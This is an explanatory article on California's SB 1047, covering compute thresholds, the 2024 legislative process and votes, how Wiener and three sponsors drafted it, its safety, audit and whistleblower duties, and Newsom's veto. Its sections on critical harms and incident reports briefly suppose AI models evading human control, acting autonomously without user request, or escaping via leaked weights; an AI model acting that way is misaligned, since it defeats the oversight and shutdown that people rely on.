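# The campaign for California's SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

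## Background: the AI safety debate and how a California bill becomes law

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from very large artificial intelligence models. It would have made developers of the most expensive models write, publish and follow plans for preventing catastrophes. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February as the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Both houses of the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

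OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, and the bill would also have covered developers based elsewhere that did business in the state. Congress had passed nothing comparable, so California's legislature was close to setting the first binding American safety rules for the industry's largest models. That is why the bill drew in national politicians, investors and some of the best-known scientists in the field.

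### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, the kind that underlies a chatbot such as ChatGPT. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, the developer runs huge quantities of text through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that its predictions improve. The total number of arithmetic operations in this process is the model's training compute. Researchers commonly approximate it as:

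training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

By this formula, training a model with a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 1047.

Compute serves as a stand-in for capability because models trained with more of it have generally been able to do more. A developer can also estimate it before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. Large amounts are expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms. SB 1047 paired the 10^26 figure with a computing cost above $100 million. In its analysis of the June 2024 version, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the time used roughly a tenth of the threshold compute, so the bill was aimed at the next generation.

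The same analysis acknowledged the measure's weakness. With better data and design, a 10^25 model might one day be capable of great harm, while a 10^26 model might prove harmless. In five years, it might also make no sense to test a 10^26 model rigorously when models a thousand times larger were in use. The European Union had already set its comparable threshold at 10^25. Newsom later made the bill's reliance on size central to his veto.

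Developers also differ in how they release a model. Some keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Models released this way are called open-weight, though many people in the SB 1047 debate called them "open source". Publishing the weights lets independent experts examine a model, but also lets people with bad intentions alter it.

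Developers usually alter an existing model by fine-tuning it, or training it further, which can take very little data. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited leaked and possibly unreliable specifications that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. According to OpenAI's guidance, a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or about 200,000 tokens, a ratio of 65 million to one. The committee's staff doubted that an original developer could guarantee the safety of every version that others might make, and much of the later dispute over open models was about this issue.

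### The catastrophes supporters had in mind

The bill's supporters worried that a model might help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or carry out a cyberattack on a power grid or water system. A model might also act on its own in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them. The bill's threshold for these harms was mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Supporters' larger fear was that people could lose control of highly capable AI systems altogether.

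Supporters did not trust the companies to deal with this voluntarily. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher and Turing Award winner, said that the companies were "locked in their race for market share and profit maximization", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of AI companies wrote in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that their employers had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight.

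Other researchers found the risk of extinction far-fetched, and some thought that discussing it drew attention away from existing harms, such as discrimination by automated decision systems. The evidence available in 2024 could not settle the matter. Even the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which strongly favoured the bill, judged it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause harm on the scale the bill addressed. Supporters of SB 1047 argued that GPT-4's successors could cause such harm, and that rules written after the first disaster would come too late.

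### The policy setting in 2023 and early 2024

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought this debate beyond the research community. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell signed it, but the laboratories did not stop.

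In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit whose political arm later co-sponsored SB 1047, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Supporters of SB 1047 could later point out that the industry's own leaders had warned of the risk of extinction.

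Governments at first relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies, which faced no penalty for breaking them. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made commitments to the White House, such as testing their models before release. Companies made further pledges around the international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024.

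President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 directed developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of safety tests. Wiener drew heavily on the order, and SB 1047 uses the same compute figure. But any president can revoke an executive order, and President Trump revoked this one in January 2025. A federal law would have been more durable, but Congress held hearings and forums on AI without passing one on the safety of frontier models.

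California had acted before when Congress did not. In 2018 it adopted a consumer privacy law and a net neutrality law, the second also by Wiener. That year the legislature also passed a nonbinding resolution on AI, ACR 215, which endorsed the Asilomar Principles, a set of 23 aspirations that researchers and others drew up in 2017. According to one of them, the risks of AI may be catastrophic or existential.

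Impatience with Washington dominated the Assembly's debate on SB 1047, judging by the floor transcript published by the nonprofit news organisation CalMatters. Assembly Member Jim Wood admitted to knowing very little about AI and argued from health policy, saying that California had passed a law on surprise medical bills and the federal government had taken five years to catch up. Al Muratsuchi, who also did not claim to understand the technology well, had asked one of the sponsors whether the bill would drive AI developers out of the state. He still voted for it, saying that Congress was not going to act.

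### How a California bill becomes law

Every bill has an author, the legislator who introduces it and decides which amendments to accept. Many also have sponsors, which in California are outside organisations that propose or help write a bill and then campaign for it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Wiener had put forward a precursor, SB 294, in September 2023. It was an intent bill, which states aims and leaves the operative rules for later.

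A new bill normally waits about a month before legislators can act on it, and then goes to one or more policy committees. The committees hold public hearings, and their staff publish an analysis that lists supporters and opponents. A committee can defeat a bill, but it often passes one on the condition that it be amended. In June 2024 the Assembly's privacy committee passed SB 1047 on the condition that it be amended to let the bill's proposed new regulator revise the compute threshold starting in 2027.

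Bills that would cost the state money then go to the appropriations committee. It moves the costlier ones to a "suspense file" and decides on them all together at a later hearing, after leaders have settled most outcomes in private. A bill held there usually goes no further that year, and the committee doesn't have to explain why it held the bill. SB 1047 went onto the suspense file in each house and came off both times with amendments. The second set, in August, changed the bill more than any other revision.

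To pass a floor vote, an ordinary bill needs a majority of all the seats in the chamber, however many members are present. That means 41 votes in the 80-member Assembly, the figure listed beside ordinary bills in the California State Assembly's *Senate Second Reading File*, and 21 in the 40-member Senate. A member can therefore hurt a bill without openly opposing it by not voting. Fifteen Assembly members were absent or did not vote on SB 1047.

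If the second house amends a bill, the bill returns to the house where it began for a vote on the changes, called concurrence. Before that vote on SB 1047, Wiener told the Senate that the Assembly had "significantly narrowed" the bill's requirements for developers, according to CalMatters' *Senate Floor* transcript. Nine senators voted no, up from one in May. The summer's campaign against the bill is a likelier cause of the increase than the amendments, which had made the bill milder.

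The governor can sign a bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. For bills passed in the last weeks of the 2024 session, the deadline was 30 September. Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of SB 1047, reminded supporters of this date in *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024) on the day of the Assembly vote. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, one day before the deadline.

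Vetoes are common in California. The California State Senate's *Senate Weekly History* (2024) records that Newsom vetoed 51 of the 381 Senate bills that reached him in 2023, or about 13 per cent. An override takes two thirds of each house, which is 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The legislature has not overridden a veto since Jerry Brown's first period as governor, which ended in 1983. SB 1047 had enough votes for an override in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly. The deadline for an override passed on 30 November 2024.

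### The final vote counts

Published accounts disagree about the last two votes on SB 1047. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), its official record, which names every member on each side. The Senate concurred 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a bill-tracking page that reproduces the legislature's log of actions.

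LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill* reported the Assembly vote as 41 to 9, the count that Wood announced from the chair. Wood called for votes eight times, compared with the usual three that afternoon, and closed the roll with exactly the 41 votes that the bill needed. Absent members can have their votes added later the same day if nobody objects and the outcome stays the same, according to *Frequently Asked Questions about Vote Changes in the California Legislature* by the lobbyist and legislative writer Chris Micheli (2024). Late additions almost certainly account for the gap between the announced count and the one in the Journal. Another bill that afternoon, SB 910, passed by 42 to 0 on the floor and by 76 to 0 in the Journal.

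The count of 49 to 15 comes from a press release by Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. Both it and the official count total 64 votes, so one member counted on the wrong side would explain the difference. This is a guess, because the Journal notes changed votes on other bills that day but none on SB 1047. The Senate count announced on the floor was 29 to 9, and one late aye would bring the ayes to 30.

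### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Wiener introduces SB 294, the intent bill |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs the executive order on AI |
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee approves it, 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee approves it, 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee releases it from the suspense file, 5–0 |
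| 21 May | Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee approves it, 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it, 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee releases it with major amendments, 11–3 |
| 28 August | Assembly passes it, 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate concurs in the Assembly's amendments, 30–9 |
| 9 September | The bill goes to the governor |
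| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes it |

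## How the senator and three sponsor organisations drafted the bill

### The San Francisco gatherings

Wiener was best known for his housing bills, and he came to AI through people in his own district. In July 2024 he told Vox (Piper, 2024) that he had started talking with AI engineers and startup founders in early 2023. Ideas for legislation took shape at the dinners and salons that followed. In a later podcast, *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), he recalled that people who worked at AI companies or had founded startups had approached him. They worried that the public was relying on non-binding pledges, and they wanted to explore a policy response.

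Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, gave a similar account on 19 August 2024 to 80,000 Hours, a podcast from a careers nonprofit. He said AI risk was a constant topic at San Francisco get-togethers and that Wiener became "really taken with" it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that someone had asked a former girlfriend of his to explain AI risk to a state senator. She worked out her pitch in the car on the way to the senator's office, and months later she heard that Wiener had taken it to heart.

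By these accounts the idea came partly from inside the industry, though from employees and founders and not from the companies' lobbyists.

### SB 294, the intent bill

Wiener published the idea in a bill, SB 294, on 13 September 2023. TIME reported that day that the bill was less than three pages long and did not specify how much computing power would bring a model under the rules. Wiener had not decided whether companies or individual employees should be liable for failing to take precautions. He also admitted that no state agency could enforce the bill "tomorrow".

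Under the outline in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, developers would have to give the state a plan describing the risks they tested for, how they meant to improve the tests, and what they would do if a test showed signs of danger. A reviewing body would assess the plans and carry out audits where needed. Cloud companies would have to check the identity of customers renting enough computing power to train a frontier model.

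Wiener's office had consulted the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team had tested early models from OpenAI and Anthropic for dangerous abilities. Its founder, Paul Christiano, endorsed SB 294 in the announcement, saying that AI companies should have clear policies for spotting early warning signs and reacting to them. The bill's scheme was very close to this, and the centre probably influenced that part of the outline. None of the three organisations that later sponsored SB 1047 appears in the announcement.

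An intent bill is meant to draw comments. Wiener said in his conversation with Frazier and colleagues that he had texted a link to the bill to venture capitalists and senior technology people, including some he expected to dislike it, but received very little feedback. Before introducing SB 1047, he said, he also sent a draft to several people who later opposed it. Some did not respond, and others called it reasonable. He would not name them, so nobody can check this part of his account.

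Wiener also remembered near silence for three months after SB 1047 appeared in February 2024. That may be true of the public argument, but by the first committee hearing, on 2 April, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had filed detailed objections. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quotes these at length.

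### The three sponsors

After publishing SB 294, Wiener looked for organisations to help turn it into a full bill. According to Calvin, Wiener contacted the three future sponsors, who put "additional technical meat on the bones". Wiener introduced the resulting bill, SB 1047, on 7 February 2024.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, the research nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk. American tax law limits how much lobbying a charity may do. In spring 2024, Calvin said on an *Emergency Pod* episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the centre had set up the Action Fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking it for help. Calvin handled much of the legal and policy work and patiently explained the bill in public. Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher and the centre's executive director, contributed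 technical knowledge. Opponents later criticised his stake in an AI safety startup.

Encode Justice was a youth organisation that Sneha Revanur had founded as a teenager. According to Alexander, it had grown in four years to about a thousand young people across every inhabited continent. Sunny Gandhi, its vice president of political affairs, joined other supporters in defending the bill in Fortune (2024). Revanur welcomed the "youth input embedded in this landmark bill" when Wiener announced it, but nobody has publicly traced a particular clause to Encode Justice. Its letter to the Judiciary Committee defended the same testing and security rules as the Action Fund's letter. It mainly contributed its members and its standing to speak for a generation that would live with AI.

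Economic Security California Action had a different political background. It is part of a national progressive network that makes grants and runs campaigns on economic power, and its director, Teri Olle, cared most about who would control AI. The group's announcement of the bill, *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024), put public computing in the headline and the safety rules further down. In its letter to the committee, the group argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models, and could favour some customers over others. As introduced, SB 1047 required cloud companies and frontier developers to publish their prices and banned price discrimination. SB 294's announcement had included no such rules, so this sponsor very likely contributed them.

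### Where CalCompute came from

CalCompute was a proposed public computing cluster that startups and researchers could use without depending on the large technology companies. Alexander, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, credited the idea to Economic Security and wrote that someone had made a deal to combine its wish list with the AI safety groups' list.

The dates make this doubtful. CalCompute was already in SB 294, and according to Calvin, Wiener contacted the sponsors only after that. Wiener's office said in September 2023 that CalCompute built on a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud. Economic Security could have advised him informally before then, but no document shows that it did.

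The sponsor probably changed how supporters presented the cluster. In SB 294, the cluster was meant for research into the safe development of large models. By February 2024, Wiener and Olle were both promoting it as a way to open AI to startups and community groups, and Olle linked it to the market power of large companies. Her statement on the day of the veto, in Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), still paired safety with "democratizing access to the technology".

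Chamber of Progress also praised CalCompute, though it opposed the rest of the bill. The Future of Life Institute worried that the bill let the state accept private donations for the cluster, because the most likely donors were the companies the bill would regulate.

### What the drafters chose

In Calvin's simplest description, SB 1047 turned the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Developers might drop their promises under competitive pressure, and a statute would attach legal consequences to doing so. The argument was also politically useful, since a company that called the duties unworkable would be disowning its own pledges.

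Calvin cited both the White House and Seoul commitments, but the Seoul summit took place three months after Wiener introduced the bill, so it cannot have shaped the original text. The bill also went further than the pledges. For example, early versions required developers to certify their safety findings under penalty of perjury. A coalition of industry associations told the Judiciary Committee that the bill was "more far-reaching than anything seen to date in voluntary commitments". It objected in particular that the rules seemed to apply to customers who fine-tuned a model.

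According to Calvin, the drafters took three categories of risk from Biden's executive order: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and AI systems that evade human control. This gave the bill a federal precedent and kept it from covering discrimination, deepfakes and job losses, which Calvin considered important but thought other legislation should handle.

The size threshold also came from the order. Wiener defended the figure to the Judiciary Committee by citing safety tests of the largest existing models. The tests suggested that these models could not yet cause the harms described in the bill but showed warning signs, so nobody could rule out dangerous abilities in the next generation without testing it.

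The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that small models could be more dangerous than large ones. Calvin accepted that the bill would miss some dangerous models. He compared the threshold to a speed limit, which cannot account for every road condition but gives drivers a clear rule. A test based on how dangerous a model seemed would have left startups unsure whether the law applied to them.

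*Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gave $100 million only as an estimate of what a 10^26 model would cost to train. The bill at that stage also covered cheaper models with similar performance, so it could in principle have applied to a small firm as training methods improved. Wiener later wrote the $100 million into the definition of a covered model, partly in response to criticism on behalf of startups. Calvin also defended the figure on practical grounds, arguing that if anyone could build a dangerous model for $10,000, California's liability law would not stop it from spreading.

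### What they left out

SB 1047 did not include licensing, strict liability or government testing, which were stronger measures that people worried about AI had proposed. Under licensing, a developer would have needed the state's permission before training or releasing a model. Strict liability would have made a developer pay for harm its model caused even if it had been careful. Government testing would have put officials, rather than the developer's own staff, in charge of examining the model.

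Wiener told Piper that he had rejected licensing, though some chief executives had called for it, and strict liability, which he described as the rule for most product liability. He wanted a "light-touch" bill that left plenty of room for innovation. Calvin called it "modest and deferential to companies". Neither gave a detailed reason for leaving out government testing, but Wiener had conceded in 2023 that no agency was ready to enforce even his outline. Calvin also saw some merit in the concern that a new state regulator would struggle to find enough money and technical talent.

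Calvin argued for relying on developers' own tests, backed by liability for carelessness, because legislators would not have to settle experts' disagreement about whether and when catastrophic risks would appear. If a developer tested its model and the dangers turned out not to exist, it would owe nothing. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, objected that the bill would impose costs even then. She was right, since developers would have to test and write plans either way. Calvin estimated, from conversations with people who knew the work, that compliance would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of training, or between $1 million and $10 million for a $100 million model.

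### Did outside groups write the bill?

Opponents described the drafting less favourably. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, from April 2024, Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank affiliated with George Mason University, wrote that the bill seemed meant to satisfy a small group who saw the spread of AI as a threat to humanity. In July, Pirate Wires' *California’s Controversial AI Bill* carried the more specific charge that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name". Ball used the same phrase about the Center for AI Safety and Hendrycks in August, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*.

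These last two articles count as one allegation, because Ball's appeared in the same publication and cited its earlier reporting for the details. His own evidence was that the centre co-sponsored the bill and that Calvin had linked the Action Fund's creation to inquiries from Wiener, which does not show who wrote any of the bill.

Calvin said on The Cognitive Revolution that the sponsors gave technical advice and suggested language, while Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions. He told 80,000 Hours that some legislators leave the details to staff and outside groups, but that Wiener was "very deeply in the details" and wanted to understand and agree with the approach. A sponsor has an interest in making the senator look independent, but the documents support Calvin's account of the main structure, much of which Wiener had published before the sponsors joined.

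| Element | SB 294, September 2023 | SB 1047, March 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above an unspecified level of computing power | 10^26 operations, or similar performance |
| Developer's duties | Submit plans for testing and responding to danger | Assess dangerous abilities before training; follow a safety protocol unless they can be ruled out |
| State oversight | An unnamed reviewing body | Frontier Model Division |
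| Liability | "Strong liability", details open | Lawsuits by the attorney general |
| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | Yes |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes |
| Pricing rules | None announced | Published prices, no unlawful discrimination |

The sponsors mostly worked on turning the middle column into the right-hand one, a large job that included many of the definitions people later fought over. The Action Fund, with its legal and technical staff, probably wrote a good share of that text, but it did not get everything it wanted. According to Ball's own article, the Center for AI Safety had proposed strict rules for models above 10^23 operations, a threshold a thousand times lower than the bill's. Legislative staff also contributed to the text. The Judiciary Committee worked out a new definition of artificial intelligence with Wiener and other interested parties and had it added to the bill.

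Outside sponsors of California bills routinely draft legislation. Ball had a stronger point when he asked whose advice had reached Wiener. The Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to effective altruism, a movement with many members who consider AI one of the gravest risks to humanity. Open Philanthropy's grants to the pro-housing movement, which Wiener championed, included $500,000 to California YIMBY, a sponsor of one of his housing bills. Ball took this as a sign of long-standing influence. The grants show that Wiener and the AI safety groups had overlapping networks, but Ball offered no evidence that housing money affected the AI bill.

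Ball wrote that legislators had turned to AI safety groups early on partly because "they were the only ones who showed up". Wiener gave a similar account, recalling that he had asked investors and technology executives for comments and heard almost nothing. The people who later fought SB 1047 hardest had their best chance to shape it in the autumn of 2023, when it was three pages long and most of its numbers were blank.

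## What the bill would have required and how it would have been enforced

The three-page outline of 2023 had grown into a bill of about 25 pages by the time it reached Newsom. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the official text that both houses passed, placed nearly all its duties on the developers of very large models. Each developer would have had to write its own safety plan, follow it and let outsiders check it. The attorney general could have sued developers that failed to do so.

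### Which models the bill covered

A newly trained model would have been a "covered model" only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Developers would have had to calculate the cost at average market prices for cloud computing when training began, so a company could not have avoided the rules by using its own cheap chips.

Fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 additional operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did that fine-tuning became the new model's developer and took on the full set of duties. Many summaries, including Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, mentioned only the cost. By that test, someone who spent more than $10 million but used fewer operations would wrongly count as a developer.

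From 2027 the Government Operations Agency, an existing state body, would have updated the two operation counts every year. It could not change the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Guide to SB 1047* that computing was getting cheaper, so the dollar amounts would soon be the harder condition to meet. The agency could then exempt more models by raising the counts, but it could not cover cheaper models by lowering them.

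Prices moved much as he expected. According to *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the law Wiener passed in 2025, experts put the cost of a 10^26-operation training run in the high tens of millions of dollars. A model trained with just over 10^26 operations would therefore have cost too little to be covered by SB 1047. OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to have trained a model that large.

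The developer's duties also extended to "covered model derivatives", meaning copies of its model, including many that other people had modified or built into other software.

### What counted as a critical harm

The duties all referred to critical harm, which the bill defined as any of the following, if a covered model or a derivative caused or "materially enabled" it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that someone created or used;
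- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

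The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties", and its last category of harm was open-ended, so courts would have had to decide what each covered.

Three exclusions narrowed the definition of critical harm. The first was for harms that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained that the words "ordinary person" kept this exclusion narrow, so an attack would still be a critical harm if a model had pieced together the bioweapon recipe from obscure virology papers. The second was for harms caused by software that included a covered model, if the model had added nothing material to the software's ability to do harm. The third was for harms that the developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model.

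The bill did not define "materially enabled." The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would often ask whether the wrongdoer could have caused the same harm without the developer's help. Under that test, a developer would not be responsible for harm caused by a criminal who altered its model but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch.

### Before training

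Before it began to train the model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by "advanced persistent threats", a security term for skilled and well-funded attackers. The developer would also have needed the ability to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training and switching off every copy under its control, but not copies of an open-weight model that other people had downloaded. In any shutdown, it would have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

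The central document was the safety and security protocol (SSP), in which the developer described the protections and tests it would use to meet its duty of reasonable care. The description had to be detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The tests had to account for later changes by other people, such as fine-tuning the model, removing its safeguards or giving it new tools, and for the possibility that someone would use the model to create another dangerous one. The developer also had to state when it would shut the model down and how it could change the protocol.

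The developer would then have had to review the protocol every year and put senior staff in charge of following it. Developers could have chosen their own tests and security measures, since the bill did not prescribe particular ones, but a court might later have judged a developer's choice careless.

### Before use or release

A second set of duties would have applied before a developer released the model or used it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. A company that kept a model private but used it for its own products would therefore have had to comply. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) had found the July version unclear on in-house models.

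At this stage the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It had to record the tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat them, and keep the records for five years after the model's withdrawal. The text did not require developers to publish their test results, although Mowshowitz told readers that it would. The developer also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions back to the model.

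The bill's strictest rule would have barred a developer from releasing a model or putting it to use if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The only exemption was for work under a federal contract whose terms strictly conflicted with the bill.

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law: the care that a sensible person would take in the same position. It does not require a developer to prove that a model is safe or to prevent every accident. The bill listed four things for a court to consider:

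- the quality of the developer's protocol;
- how faithfully the developer had followed it;
- how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

None of these was conclusive. The comparison with other developers would probably have mattered most, because judges have few other standards for a new technology. One company's stronger protocol would have made its rivals' weaker ones harder to defend, but if the whole industry had been lax, each company could have cited the others' practices in its defense.

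### Publication, audits and incident reports

Before training began, the developer would have had to publish its protocol and send a copy to the attorney general. It could have redacted passages only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and the attorney general could have requested the full version. The developer would have had to publish any material change to the protocol within 30 days.

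From 1 January 2026, each developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, and publish the auditor's report on the same terms as the protocol. The Government Operations Agency would have had until 1 January 2027 to issue binding rules for these audits, so auditors could have had only "best practices" to guide them in the first round.

The developer would have had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, within 30 days of first using or releasing a model and every year after that. The statement would have had to estimate the critical harms the model might cause and the chance that the developer could follow its protocol fully and still fail to prevent them.

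Serious problems could not wait for the annual statement. A developer had 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general, counted from when it learned of the incident or had good reason to believe that one had occurred. The bill defined this as an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by any of four means:

- a covered model or derivative "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user";
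- for the weights of a covered model or derivative, any escape, theft, misappropriation, malicious use, accidental release or unauthorised access;
- the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, including those that limit people's ability to modify a covered model or derivative;
- unauthorised use of a covered model or derivative to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

Each of the four kinds of event counted as an incident only if it raised the risk of a critical harm, though no harm had to follow. A model doing something nobody had asked for, for example, was not enough by itself. A developer would have had to report even a theft that no reasonable precaution could have stopped, because the text did not limit incidents to events that were the developer's fault. Mowshowitz read the definition as including that limit.

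### Whistleblowers

Audits and reports depend largely on what a company chooses to show, but the bill would also have protected employees who reported problems themselves. A developer could not have stopped employees from going to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or punished them for going, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking the safety rules. The same protection would have applied if they believed that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if no law had been broken and the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover. "Employee" included contractors, company officers and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

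The bill would also have required developers to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give each complainant a monthly update on the investigation. Every quarter, developers would have had to send each complaint and their response to the directors and officers not implicated in the complaint. The attorney general could have published a complaint, with confidential or dangerous details removed, if that served the public interest.

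### Computing clusters, the Board and CalCompute

The bill would have placed a smaller set of duties on companies that rented out very large computing clusters, defined as linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to establish who the customer was, how it was paying and whether it meant to train one. The operator would also have had to keep records of these checks for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's work. These requirements, similar to the "know your customer" rules that banks follow, were meant to stop developers from secretly training covered models on rented machines.

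Under the bill, the Government Operations Agency would have written regulations and guidance, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, weapons of mass destruction and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee two further members. No member could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated, so the industry seat could hardly have gone to an employee of a leading laboratory.

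Under the bill, the board could approve new computing thresholds and binding rules for auditors, but it could not block a model. Developers only had to "consider" the agency's safety guidance.

The bill would have set up a 14-member consortium to design CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster that would preferably be based within the University of California. The consortium would have had to report to the legislature by 1 January 2026. This part of the bill would have taken effect only if a later state budget paid for it.

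### Enforcement before and after harm

The attorney general would have enforced the safety duties through civil lawsuits, and the bill created no criminal penalties. The remedies the attorney general could seek would have depended mainly on whether anyone had been hurt or was about to be.

Before that point the main remedy was an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) gave two examples: a court might order a developer to repair an egregious vulnerability, or to reduce an unreasonable risk before continuing to sell the model. Calvin noted that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. A developer that published a poor protocol, or none, would have faced at worst a court order, unless its failure had created an imminent danger. Mowshowitz, who supported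 the bill, found it "rather scary" that serious fines would come only after large harms.

The bill would have allowed minor fines earlier in a few cases. A developer that retaliated against a whistleblower would have faced the existing penalties under the state's Labor Code. Cluster operators and auditors could have owed up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations.

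The large civil penalties would have applied only from 1 January 2026, and only to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that amounted to an imminent risk to public safety. One death caused by a breach of the bill would have been enough, even if the harm did not reach $500 million. The maximum penalty would have been 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 per cent for any later violation, based on market prices at the time of training.

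On top of the penalty, a court could award damages for the actual loss, punitive damages and legal costs. Developers could not use contracts to shift this liability onto their customers. The court could hold companies in a group jointly liable if they had unreasonably structured the group to avoid liability and this would frustrate recovery.

### A worked example

Suppose firm A trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which cost $150 million at market prices, and publishes the weights. Firm B spends $12 million fine-tuning one copy, and firm C spends $2 million fine-tuning another. All three pay the same price for computing power.

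Firm A is over both limits and owes every duty described above. Firm B has spent more than $10 million, but at firm A's price of $75 million per 10^26 operations, its $12 million buys only about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, roughly half the bill's threshold for a fine-tuned model. Firm B is therefore not a developer, and neither is firm C.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | $150 million | $12 million | $2 million |
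| Operations | 2 × 10^26 | about 1.6 × 10^25 | about 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Developer under the bill? | Yes | No | No |
| Safety duties under the bill | All | None | None |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $15 million | None | None |
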